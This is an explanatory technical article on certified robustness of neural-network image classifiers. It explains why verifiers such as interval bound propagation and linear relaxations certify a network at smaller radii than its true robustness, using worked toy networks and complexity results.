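# Certified robustness and the choice of certification bound: why a model can be robust at one radius and uncertified at another

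## Perturbation bounds, certificates and certified radius

Certified robustness is a proof that, for a given input, no change up to a stated size can turn a machine-learning classifier's correct answer into a wrong one. Interest in such proofs grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a human to notice, so that a neural network misclassifies them. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that a small network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, classified 99.2% of the unaltered test digits correctly, but only 6.4% under a simple one-step attack that could shift the brightness of each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

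The two main ways to defend a network are to train it on altered inputs until known attacks mostly fail and to try to prove mathematically that no attack of a given size can succeed. Each requires a limit on how much an input can change, and the two limits may differ. A network can resist attacks very well at one size even when nobody can prove that it is robust at that size, and the same network may be provably robust on many inputs at a smaller size.

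### The threat model

A threat model lays down what the attacker knows and may do. Work on certificates mostly assumes the strongest case, as Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, explain: the attacker has the network's full architecture and parameters. The only restriction is on the change to the input. Given an original input $x_0$, the attacker may submit any $x$ from the set

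$$B_{p,\epsilon}(x_0) = \{x : \|x - x_0\|_p \le \epsilon\},$$

known as the epsilon-ball. The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation radius, and $p$ selects the norm, which is the way of measuring distance. The $\ell_\infty$ norm (read "l-infinity") takes the largest change to any single coordinate. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the $\ell_1$ norm adds up all the changes. In two dimensions the $\ell_\infty$ ball is a square, the $\ell_2$ ball a circle and the $\ell_1$ ball a diamond.

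For an image, an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $\epsilon$ lets every pixel value move independently by up to $\epsilon$. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software rescales to between 0 and 1. A radius of 8/255 therefore lets each value move by eight steps, or about 3% of the full range. This is the most common setting for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the ball around it is a cube in 3,072 dimensions, far too large to check point by point. Papers on MNIST tend to use larger radii, such as 0.1 and 0.3, because the digits are nearly black and white. A radius above 0.5 makes little sense because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, it lets an attacker turn any picture into a uniform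 grey, which would fool any classifier.

### Searching for the worst case

The usual way to harden a network is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues formulated as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $y$ for the correct label, and $L$ for the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the largest loss an attacker can cause with a change $\delta$ within the radius, and in the outer minimum the defender chooses $\theta$ to make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average.

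Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly at reasonable cost for a network of useful size. The standard substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD), a local search. It starts from a random point in the ball and repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big).$$

PGD changes each pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ then moves any point outside the ball back into it. For MNIST, Mądry's group ran 40 steps of size 0.01 inside a radius of 0.3. For CIFAR-10, with pixels on a 0-to-255 scale, they ran 7 steps of size 2 inside a radius of 8. They then updated the parameters as if the search had found the true worst case.

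Projected gradient descent (PGD) can underestimate the worst-case loss, possibly by a lot, because it may stop at a point in the ball where the loss is below the maximum. Mądry's group had some reason to think the shortfall was small. They restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found many distinct local maxima, nearly all with similar loss, but they conceded that isolated higher maxima could exist. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of PGD missing one. Against a seemingly robust network, PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts could not change the classification of a handwritten eight within a radius of 0.1. Exhaustive search found an altered image within the same radius that the network classifies as a two.

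A network's measured accuracy under attack also falls as the attack searches harder. At radius 0.3, the same adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues scored 95.6% against a one-step attack, 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD, 91.8% against 100 steps, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. Any such figure is an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy, and *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that a stronger attack brings the bound closer to the true value.

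### Two things called a bound

The word "bound" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean the size of the perturbation, as in "adversarial bound" or "certification bound", or the result of a calculation that encloses everything the network could output, as in "a tight bound" or "a loose bound". The two are easy to confuse because a proof can fail on account of either one. The remedy is to try a smaller perturbation if the perturbation is too large, or a better calculation if the calculation is too crude. Below, "radius" always means the size of the perturbation, and "bounding method" means the calculation.

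The training radius can also differ from the verification radius. The training radius is the one used to compute attacks or bounds while the network learns, and the verification radius is the one at which a proof is later sought. Some papers, including *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2021), use separate notation for the two. Developers sometimes make them different on purpose. Gowal and colleagues observed that training at a larger radius than the test radius can improve generalisation, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) uses an automatic search to set how much the training radius is scaled.

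### Radii for one input, accuracies for many

Every correctly classified input has a true robust radius: the distance within which no change alters the correct prediction. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, define it from the other side, as the point where failures begin:

$$\epsilon^*(x_0) = \inf\{\epsilon \ge 0 : \text{some } x \text{ with } \|x-x_0\| \le \epsilon \text{ is misclassified}\}.$$

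The certified radius is the largest radius at which a particular verifier can prove the prediction correct. If the verifier is sound, meaning it never certifies a false claim, the certified radius cannot exceed the true robust radius. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) defines both radii and uses the certified radius to measure how tight a verification method is. This works because the true robust radius depends only on the network and the input, while the certified radius also depends on the verifier, so a better verifier raises the certified radius without making the network more robust.

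The usual summary for a whole test set is certified accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at the verification radius. It equals ordinary accuracy at radius zero and never rises as the radius grows, since each input drops out once the radius passes its certified radius. *REaaS* (2023) shows that the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius equals the average certified radius over the test inputs.

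Suppose a network correctly classifies five test images with true robust radii of 0.05, 0.12, 0.22, 0.28 and 0.35, and a verifier certifies them to radii of 0.04, 0.09, 0.11, 0.14 and 0.16.

| Verification radius | True robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0% |

At 0.2 the network is robust on three images out of five and certified on none. Looking at only one row could lead a reader to call the network worthless (the last row) or the verifier nearly adequate (the middle row). For a related reason, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, recommend reporting the whole distribution of per-input radii rather than robust accuracy at a single radius. Two networks with similar robust accuracy at a preset radius can differ a great deal in how much further each input could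 move before the prediction fails, and a single percentage doesn't show this.

In practice nobody knows the middle column for a large network. What people have is a bracket around it:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{empirical robust accuracy}.$$

The left inequality holds because every certified input is robust. The right one holds because a robust input survives every attack, including the one used in the evaluation. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) likewise describes attacks as overestimating robustness and certificates as underestimating it. All three quantities must refer to the same inputs, norm and radius. A certified accuracy at 2/255 and an attack result at 8/255 can't be combined this way, because they bound robust accuracy at different radii.

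The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, which bracket a network's true robust accuracy, varies widely. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark of training methods, reports results for MNIST at radius 0.3. A network trained with interval bound propagation, which builds a bounding method that takes little compute into the training loss, had 93.80% certified accuracy and 94.30% accuracy under attack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point. A network trained with PGD had a similar accuracy under attack, 93.83%, but its certified accuracy was about zero. These two figures only place its true robust accuracy somewhere between about zero and 93.83%.

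The zero is tentative because it rests on the first ten test images, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds each. Li and colleagues note that complete (exhaustive) verification can certify high robustness for small networks trained with strong empirical defences, while most methods that need less computation cannot. The true value for such networks therefore probably lies nearer the top of the bracket than the bottom. But this is an inference from other networks, and certifying this one would require a proof.

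### Proved, refuted or undecided

For each wrong class, the worst-case margin is the largest amount by which that class's score can exceed the correct class's score anywhere in the perturbation ball. The input is robust if this margin is negative for every wrong class. An incomplete verifier, as Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) describe in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, computes a guaranteed upper bound on each margin. If every bound is negative, so is every margin, which proves the input robust. If any bound is zero or positive, the verifier cannot certify the input, even though the true margin may still be negative.

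Given enough time, a complete verifier finds either a proof of robustness or a counterexample. However, the problem is NP-complete, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network, so real runs have a time limit. Even a complete verifier therefore has three possible outcomes at a given radius: robustness is proved, refuted by a concrete example, or left undecided.

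*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the annual competition for verification tools scores these outcomes. Each problem fixes a network, a property to prove and a time limit. For a robustness problem, the property is defined by one input and one radius. A correct proof or a correct counterexample earns 10 points, a time-out or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce the offending input, which the organisers can check by running the network on it.

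"Uncertified" covers both inputs for which an adversarial example has been found and inputs for which the verifier ran out of time or was too imprecise to decide. Maleki and colleagues call a robust input that stays uncertified a false negative. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, fell back on a looser method if it failed, and counted the image as attackable if both failed. They warned that their verified error rates might therefore be too high.

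Reports would be more informative if they gave separate shares for inputs proved robust, inputs shown not to be robust, and inputs left undecided. Suppose a verifier proves 40% of test inputs robust at some radius, 25% are misclassified or have a known counterexample, and 35% remain undecided. True robust accuracy then lies between 40% and 75%, but a reported certified accuracy of 40% gives only the lower bound.

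### Carrying a result from one radius to another

Results at different radii are connected by set inclusion. If $\epsilon_1 < \epsilon_2$, then every point within $\epsilon_1$ of $x_0$ is also within $\epsilon_2$ of it, so

$$B_{p,\epsilon_1}(x_0) \subseteq B_{p,\epsilon_2}(x_0).$$

A proof that the network is right everywhere in the larger ball also covers the smaller ball inside it, so there is no need to run the verifier again. Elsaleh and colleagues formally state that the query at the smaller radius is a refinement of the query at the larger one, and that whatever the verifier has ruled out for the larger query stays ruled out for the smaller.

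Unlike a certificate, which also holds at smaller radii, a counterexample also holds at larger ones. An altered input that fools the network within $\epsilon_1$ also lies within any larger $\epsilon_2$, so the network is not robust at $\epsilon_2$ either. An undecided result at one radius does not establish whether the network is robust at any other.

A certificate at radius $\epsilon_1$ also does not extend to a larger radius $\epsilon_2$. The larger ball contains points between $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ from the original input that the proof does not cover. The network may classify all of them correctly, or it may fail just beyond $\epsilon_1$. Attack results illustrate how abrupt the change can be. When Mądry and colleagues varied the attack radius on an MNIST network they had trained at 0.3, accuracy held up at radii below 0.3 and dropped sharply at radii slightly above it.

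The same reasoning works across norms, with a large loss in one direction. The $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ sits inside the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$, so an $\ell_\infty$ certificate covers it. Converting an $\ell_2$ certificate to $\ell_\infty$ requires dividing its radius by the square root of the number of coordinates, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10. An $\ell_2$ certificate at 0.5 therefore guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only about 0.009, or a little over 2/255.

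A proof of robustness at one radius also covers every smaller radius, and a counterexample at one radius also rules out every larger one, so a verifier can use binary search to look for the true robust radius. It tests the midpoint of the remaining interval. A proof raises the lower end to that point, a counterexample lowers the upper end to it, and the search stops when the two ends are close enough. Elsaleh and colleagues ran this search on 1,000 MNIST images with a fully connected network, aiming for a precision of 0.001. Their faster version finished within the time limit for 185 of the images.

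## Theory: why a proof that works at a small radius fails at a larger one

An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on the network's worst-case margin. As the radius grows, both the true margin and the bound fall, and the bound usually falls faster. This leaves a range of radii at which the network is still robust but the proof fails. Even a network small enough to check by hand can have such a range.

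### Two ways of bounding a network

These networks alternate affine and activation layers. An affine layer turns a vector $z$ into $Wz+b$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights and $b$ is a vector of constants. An activation layer applies a fixed function to each unit, usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\mathrm{ReLU}(y)=\max(y,0)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

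Interval bound propagation (IBP) assigns each unit a lower and an upper limit and works out these limits one layer at a time. For an affine layer, Gowal and colleagues describe each interval by its centre $\mu$ and half-width $r$, and use the rules

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix $W$ without its minus signs. The new limits are $l=\mu'-r'$ and $u=\mu'+r'$. The ReLU never decreases, so its output lies between $\mathrm{ReLU}(l)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$. The calculation starts with the original input as the centre and a half-width of $\epsilon$ for every coordinate, and it takes about as much computing as running the network twice.

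IBP takes little compute because it bounds each unit separately, but this also makes it imprecise. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, illustrate the loss of precision with the function $x-x$, which is always zero. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic subtracts $[0,1]$ from $[0,1]$ and gets $[-1,1]$, because it treats the two occurrences of $x$ as independent.

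Linear relaxation keeps such records. It describes each unit by straight-line expressions in the units before it, so affine layers go through exactly and only the ReLUs need approximating. Even among the ReLUs, many need no approximation. If $l \ge 0$, the unit is always on and simply copies its input. If $u \le 0$, it is always off and outputs zero. The remaining case is an unstable ReLU, with $l<0<u$, which may be on or off depending on where in the ball the input lies. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, enclose it between two parallel lines:

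$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,y \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(y) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(y-l).$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from $(l,0)$ to $(u,u)$, and is the lowest straight line that stays on or above the graph over the whole interval. There is more choice about the lower line. CROWN and DeepPoly use the line $0$ if the interval reaches further below zero than above it, and the line $y$ if it reaches further above. The triangle relaxation keeps both of these lower lines at once. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) describes CROWN and DeepPoly in a common notation with the other methods.

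To bound the network's output, the verifier writes it as a weighted sum of the last ReLUs and replaces each ReLU with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its weight. It repeats this for each earlier layer in turn until only the input coordinates are left. The worst corner of the ball is then easy to find. Along the way, positive and negative contributions from the same coordinate cancel, which cannot happen with intervals.

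### A network with three different radii

It is convenient here to measure the margin from the side of the correct class, as its lead over a wrong class. A verifier then has to show that the margin stays above zero everywhere in the ball. Take a network with two inputs, two ReLUs and the margin

$$m(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

The original input is the origin, where the margin is 1, and an attacker may move each coordinate by up to $\epsilon$ in either direction.

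If both ReLUs are on, their outputs add up to $2x_1$, which is at most $2\epsilon$. If only one is on, its output is also at most $2\epsilon$. The true lowest margin is therefore $1-2\epsilon$, at the corner $(\epsilon,\epsilon)$, so the true robust radius is 0.5.

IBP bounds both $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ between $-2\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$. Each ReLU then lies between 0 and $2\epsilon$, so IBP proves only that the margin is at least $1-4\epsilon$. This bound is too pessimistic because no single input can bring both ReLUs to $2\epsilon$, since the first reaches it only if $x_2=\epsilon$ and the second only if $x_2=-\epsilon$.

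For the linear relaxation, $l=-2\epsilon$ and $u=2\epsilon$, which makes the slope $u/(u-l)$ equal to one half. Both ReLUs enter the margin with a minus sign, so the lower bound on the margin uses their upper lines:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) \le \tfrac12(x_1+x_2)+\epsilon, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2) \le \tfrac12(x_1-x_2)+\epsilon.$$

Adding the two upper lines cancels $x_2$ and leaves $x_1+2\epsilon$, which is at most $3\epsilon$. The relaxation therefore proves a margin of at least $1-3\epsilon$. The remaining error comes from bounding each ReLU with straight lines. At the point $(\epsilon,0)$, for example, each ReLU outputs $\epsilon$, while its upper line allows $1.5\epsilon$.

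| Radius | True worst margin | Linear relaxation | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.4 |

The true robust radius is 0.5, but linear relaxation certifies the input only up to 0.333 and IBP only up to 0.25. At a radius of 0.4, the input is robust but neither method certifies it. Neither method certifies it at 0.6 either, and there an attacker can change the prediction by moving the input to the corner $(0.6, 0.6)$. The bound is negative in both cases, so a negative bound alone doesn't show whether an attack exists.

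Different linear bounds would have closed the gap at 0.4. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) derives the tightest convex relaxation of a ReLU combined with the affine function that feeds it, given bounds on each of that function's inputs. In the example, this gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)\le \epsilon+x_2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)\le\epsilon-x_2$, which add up to $2\epsilon$, the true maximum of the sum. The ordinary triangle relaxation cannot improve on the lower bound of $1-3\epsilon$, because it has the same upper line as the other linear methods. According to the same paper, however, finding the tightest relaxation of a whole network is no easier than solving the original verification problem.

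### Splitting the unstable ReLUs

Branch and bound removes the approximation one ReLU at a time. If the bound on the whole ball is inconclusive, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem in two, with its input at most zero in one part and at least zero in the other. That ReLU is linear in each part, so it no longer needs a relaxation. The verifier bounds both parts and splits again wherever the bound is still too weak.

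In the example at radius 0.4, the first split could be on $x_1+x_2$. Where this sum is at most zero, the first ReLU outputs zero and the second at most 0.8, so the margin is at least 0.2. Where the sum is at least zero, the first ReLU equals $x_1+x_2$, but the second is still relaxed, and the bound at the corner $(0.4,0.4)$ is still −0.2. This part needs a second split, on $x_1-x_2$. If both ReLUs are active, their outputs add up to $2x_1$, which is at most 0.8. If only the first is active, it outputs at most 0.8. The margin is therefore at least 0.2 in all three final parts, so the verifier has proved the input robust.

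The same three parts give $1-2\epsilon$, the true worst margin, at any radius. The linear relaxation succeeds without splitting up to a radius of 0.333, but between 0.333 and 0.5 the proof takes three parts. A larger radius can therefore make a proof require more computation well before it makes the proof impossible.

In general, $k$ unstable ReLUs can lead to $2^k$ parts, although the verifier often settles a part long before it has split every ReLU. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes how leading verifiers combine a convex relaxation, which gives quick bounds, with branch and bound, which refines them. How far the verifier gets within a time limit depends largely on how many ReLUs are unstable and how loose the first bound is, both of which depend on the radius.

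### Larger radii make more ReLUs unstable

In the first layer, one can calculate exactly when a ReLU becomes unstable. A unit with weights $w$ and constant $b$ has centre $w\cdot x_0+b$ and half-width $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Its interval reaches past zero as soon as

$$\epsilon > \frac{|w\cdot x_0+b|}{\|w\|_1}.$$

Every first-layer unit has such a threshold, and increasing the radius can only push more units past theirs. Deeper layers have no equally simple formula, but increasing the radius has the same effect there. Baader and colleagues show that enlarging the input box never shrinks an interval anywhere in the network, so a ReLU that is unstable under IBP at one radius is unstable at every larger one.

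Each unstable ReLU also becomes more costly to approximate. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at $y=0$, where the gap is

$$\frac{-ul}{u-l} = \frac{r^2-\mu^2}{2r}.$$

For a unit with centre 1, the gap is zero at a half-width of 1, 0.75 at a half-width of 2 and 1.875 at a half-width of 4. So the total error grows because more units contribute to it and each contributes more.

The example network shows the transition if the original input is $(0.3, 0)$ instead of the origin. Both ReLUs now have centre 0.3 and half-width $2\epsilon$, so they stay on for every input in the ball until the radius reaches 0.15. Up to that radius, the linear relaxation gives the exact worst-case margin, $0.4-2\epsilon$. Beyond it, the relaxation gives a lower bound of $0.55-3\epsilon$, which falls by 3 per unit of radius while the true margin falls by 2. The relaxation therefore certifies the input to a radius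 of 0.183, while the true robust radius is 0.2. IBP gives $0.4-4\epsilon$ at every radius and certifies the input only to 0.1. Its bound is loose even while both ReLUs are stable, because it loses the cancellation of $x_2$.

Even a small share of unstable units can be too many to split into active and inactive cases. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) cites a share of about 1% for the networks and radii that papers usually consider. In a network with 10,000 ReLUs, that is 100 units, which gives $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, combinations of cases. Many of these combinations cannot occur for any input, and good bounds eliminate many more at once. But a verifier that has to check even a tiny fraction of them one by one will run out of time.

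### Interval widths multiply with depth

IBP's error also builds up from layer to layer. Consider a layer that replaces $(x_1,x_2)$ with $\big((x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2,\,(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2\big)$. Applying it twice gives back the original vector, so after ten layers the true half-width of each coordinate is still $\epsilon$. Under IBP, every layer multiplies the half-width by $\sqrt2$, so after ten layers it is $32\epsilon$.

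Mao and colleagues give the general formula for networks made only of linear layers. The exact half-widths and the IBP half-widths are, respectively,

$$\big|W_L\cdots W_1\big|\,\epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad |W_L|\cdots|W_1|\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ stands for a vector with the radius in every entry. In the exact version, one multiplies the matrices first, so that positive and negative weights can cancel, and removes the minus signs at the end. IBP removes them in every layer, before anything can cancel. For a network with two layers, the versions agree on every input box only if all routes from a given input to a given output have the same sign. This is a severe restriction. If no weights are zero and the network has $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, it leaves only $2d-1$ of the $d^2$ signs in the overall matrix free to choose, or 19 out of 100 when $d$ is 10.

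Networks with random weights, as at the start of training, are far from meeting this condition. Mao's group define tightness as the exact width divided by the IBP width, and show that for two linear layers it shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of hidden units. With 500 hidden units, tightness is about 0.056, so the IBP interval is about 18 times as wide as the exact one. Tightness also falls exponentially with depth. By their formula, a four-layer linear network with at least 500 units in each hidden layer has a tightness of at most about 0.003. Wide two-layer ReLU networks are about 1.4 times as tight as linear ones.

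*Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) estimates how much wider the average interval becomes from one layer to the next, including the effect of the ReLUs, which halve the width. Under Xavier initialisation, a standard way of choosing starting weights, the factor is $\tfrac14\sqrt n$ for a layer whose units each receive $n$ inputs. For one fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs per unit, the factor is 45. The paper proposes smaller starting weights that bring it down to 1. However, as Mao's group point out, smaller weights shrink the exact interval just as much, so tightness does not improve.

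For a linear network, the true worst margin and the IBP bound both equal the original input's margin at radius zero and decrease linearly as the radius grows, so the certified radius is the true robust radius multiplied by the tightness of the margin. At a tightness of 0.056, an input with a true robust radius of 0.3 would have a certified radius of about 0.017.

### Why certified accuracy can fall to zero at once

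How quickly certified accuracy falls as the radius grows depends on the spread of the test inputs' certified radii. If these radii are close together, nearly all the inputs lose certification at about the same radius.

Suppose adversarial training at radius 0.3 produces a network whose true robust radii on a set of test inputs lie between 0.30 and 0.36. Suppose also that a verifier certifies each input to half its true radius, which is plausible for a linear relaxation, since Weng and colleagues found gaps of a factor of two to three on small networks. The certified radii then lie between 0.15 and 0.18. Certified accuracy on these inputs falls from 100% just below 0.15 to 0% just above 0.18, so it is zero at the training radius of 0.3, although every input is robust there.

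True robust radii may bunch up in this way because adversarial training only includes attacks within the training radius, so it does not directly train the network to be robust beyond that radius. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues fits this pattern, as its accuracy under attack dropped sharply just beyond its training radius of 0.3. So does the PGD-trained network in the CTBENCH benchmark, which withstood most attacks at 0.3 but had almost no certified accuracy there. But a result at a single radius cannot confirm the explanation, because a network that is not robust would also have no certified accuracy. Certifying the same network at several smaller radii would be more informative. If many inputs have certificates at 0.15 and none at 0.2, the verifier's limits are a likely cause of the near-zero certified accuracy at 0.3, though a real loss of robustness in between remains possible.

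### The cost of an exact answer

A method that always found the true worst margin quickly would close the gap, but complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that none exists. Finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it, but an algorithm that always found one quickly, whenever one exists, could also be used to solve every other problem in NP quickly. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible. Proving that there is no counterexample is harder in another way. A single input is enough to refute robustness, but nobody knows of a comparably short proof that works for every robust network.

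The problem stays hard even for very simple networks. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves this for networks with one layer and simple conditions on the input and output. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extends the hardness proof to networks that use only ReLU activations and adds a step missing from the original argument for NP-completeness.

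Even an approximate radius can be hard to compute. Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a certified $\ell_1$ radius within a factor of $0.99\ln n$ of the true one, where $n$ is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, this factor is about 9. The theorem covers only the $\ell_1$ norm and rules out only a guarantee that holds for every network, so an efficient method may still come much closer on most of the networks that people train.

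Under a standard assumption called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a network can be hard to verify even if it has only a few inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under this assumption, naive enumeration is essentially the best possible method for deciding whether a network's output is ever positive. The exponent in that method's running time is the number of inputs multiplied by one less than the number of layers.

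*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that verification stays hard after a little noise is added to the network's parameters, so the difficulty does not depend on rare arrangements of weights. As *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) explains, the argument adds independent random noise to every parameter before verification begins. Even then, no complete verifier runs in polynomial time in the sense of smoothed analysis, which averages over the noise, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP efficiently.

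These theorems describe how the work grows in the worst case over all networks, not how hard it is to verify a particular network at a particular radius. If the ball is small enough that no ReLU is unstable, the network is linear within it, and a linear relaxation finds the exact answer in one pass. At a larger radius, the same network and input may need a very large number of splits.

### What certifiable networks can and cannot represent

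Although checking an arbitrary network can be hard, Baader and colleagues prove that some networks are easy to check. For every continuous function on a closed, bounded region and every tolerance $\delta$, some ReLU network approximates the function and has IBP limits within $\delta$ of the function's minimum and maximum on every input box. In principle, then, any accurate and truly robust network has a counterpart that is about as accurate and that IBP can certify about as well as an exact verifier could certify the original.

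Certifiability therefore depends on more than the function a network computes. In one of their examples, two small networks both compute the function that falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. On this interval, IBP gives the exact output range, 0 to 1, for one network and a range of 0 to 1.5 for the other. An attacker would find no difference between them, since their outputs are identical.

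The theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but it gives no practical way to find one. In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) extend the theorem from ReLUs to most common activation functions and note that the known constructions are exponentially large. They also show that no efficient construction is possible, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. An efficient construction would make it easy to approximate the output range of an arbitrary network, which is itself a hard problem. Turning a robust network into a provably robust one is therefore hard in general.

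There are also robust classifiers for which IBP must fail at some radius. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) use three points on a line, with −2 and 2 in one class and 0 in the other. A network can be robust on all three at every radius below 1, and they construct one with a single hidden layer. Any network this robust must change its answer exactly at −1 and 1, so its output is zero at both. They prove that if a ReLU network gives the same output at two inputs, IBP's output bounds include that value for some input interval strictly between them. The bounds therefore include zero for some interval strictly between −1 and 1, so the certificate for the middle point fails at some radius below 1, whatever the network's size or shape.

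This is compatible with the existence theorem. For any fixed radius below 1, such as 0.99, there is a network that IBP certifies on all three points, but IBP cannot certify any single network on all three at every radius below 1.

Mirman's group study points placed at the even numbers, with alternating classes. They show that at radius $\alpha$, IBP cannot certify any network with one hidden layer on $\lceil 2/\alpha\rceil+5$ or more of these points. Certification becomes impossible at 25 points for radius 0.1 and at only 9 for radius 0.5, although robust networks with one hidden layer exist for any number of points.

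Even tighter relaxations cannot give exact bounds for some functions. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, ask which functions have a network whose bounds are exact on every input box. For functions of one variable, such networks exist for all monotone functions under IBP, and also for convex functions under linear relaxations. For the maximum of two variables, $x$ and $y$, no finite ReLU network has exact bounds on every box under any relaxation that treats each ReLU separately. For example, if the network computes the maximum as $y+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$, with both inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives an upper limit of 1.5, while the true maximum is 1.

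Bounding several ReLUs together gives the exact limit of 1 for this network. However, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that for any fixed convex relaxation, no matter how much computation it uses, there are networks on which its error is arbitrarily large. They also checked their proofs by computer in the Lean proof language.

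A convex relaxation can fail when the set of points that inputs reach inside the network is not convex. In one example, the first layers turn a square of inputs into a triangle with two thin spikes along the axes. Any convex region containing this shape also contains the space between the spikes, including the point $(1,1)$, which no input reaches. The later layers output 0 at that point and at least 1 at every point that inputs do reach, so the relaxation cannot prove a lower bound above 0. Scaling up the last layer makes the error arbitrarily large.

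Splitting avoids this obstacle because the shape is convex within a small enough part. Mao, Zhang and Vechev therefore recommend using convex relaxations inside branch and bound rather than alone. But in one of their examples, the verifier has to split every unstable ReLU before the triangle relaxation becomes exact.

### From theorems to trained networks

These results do not determine how a particular trained network will perform at a particular radius. The existence theorems do not show that training will find a certifiable network of reasonable size. The impossibility theorems concern exact bounds on every box, or certificates at every radius up to the limit, whereas certifying a test image only requires a positive margin in one ball.

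Mirman and colleagues offer their three-point result as an explanation for the gap on CIFAR-10, where the best certified accuracy at the time was about 60% and the best ordinary accuracy was above 95%. This seems to claim too much for the result, because for deep networks the theorem establishes that some radius below the limit stays uncertified but sets no minimum for how much is lost. The theorem would still hold if IBP certified a network to 99% of the limit.

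NP-completeness has a similar weakness as an explanation, because a problem that is hard in general can be easy for a suitably trained network, such as the IBP-trained MNIST network in CTBENCH. The results on random weights also apply only to the start of training. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, training with IBP bounds raised tightness a great deal, while training on PGD attacks barely changed it. An adversarially trained network may therefore be robust and still keep much of its initial looseness. Only measurements on the network itself can establish how much of its missing certified accuracy comes from that looseness and how much from a real lack of robustness.

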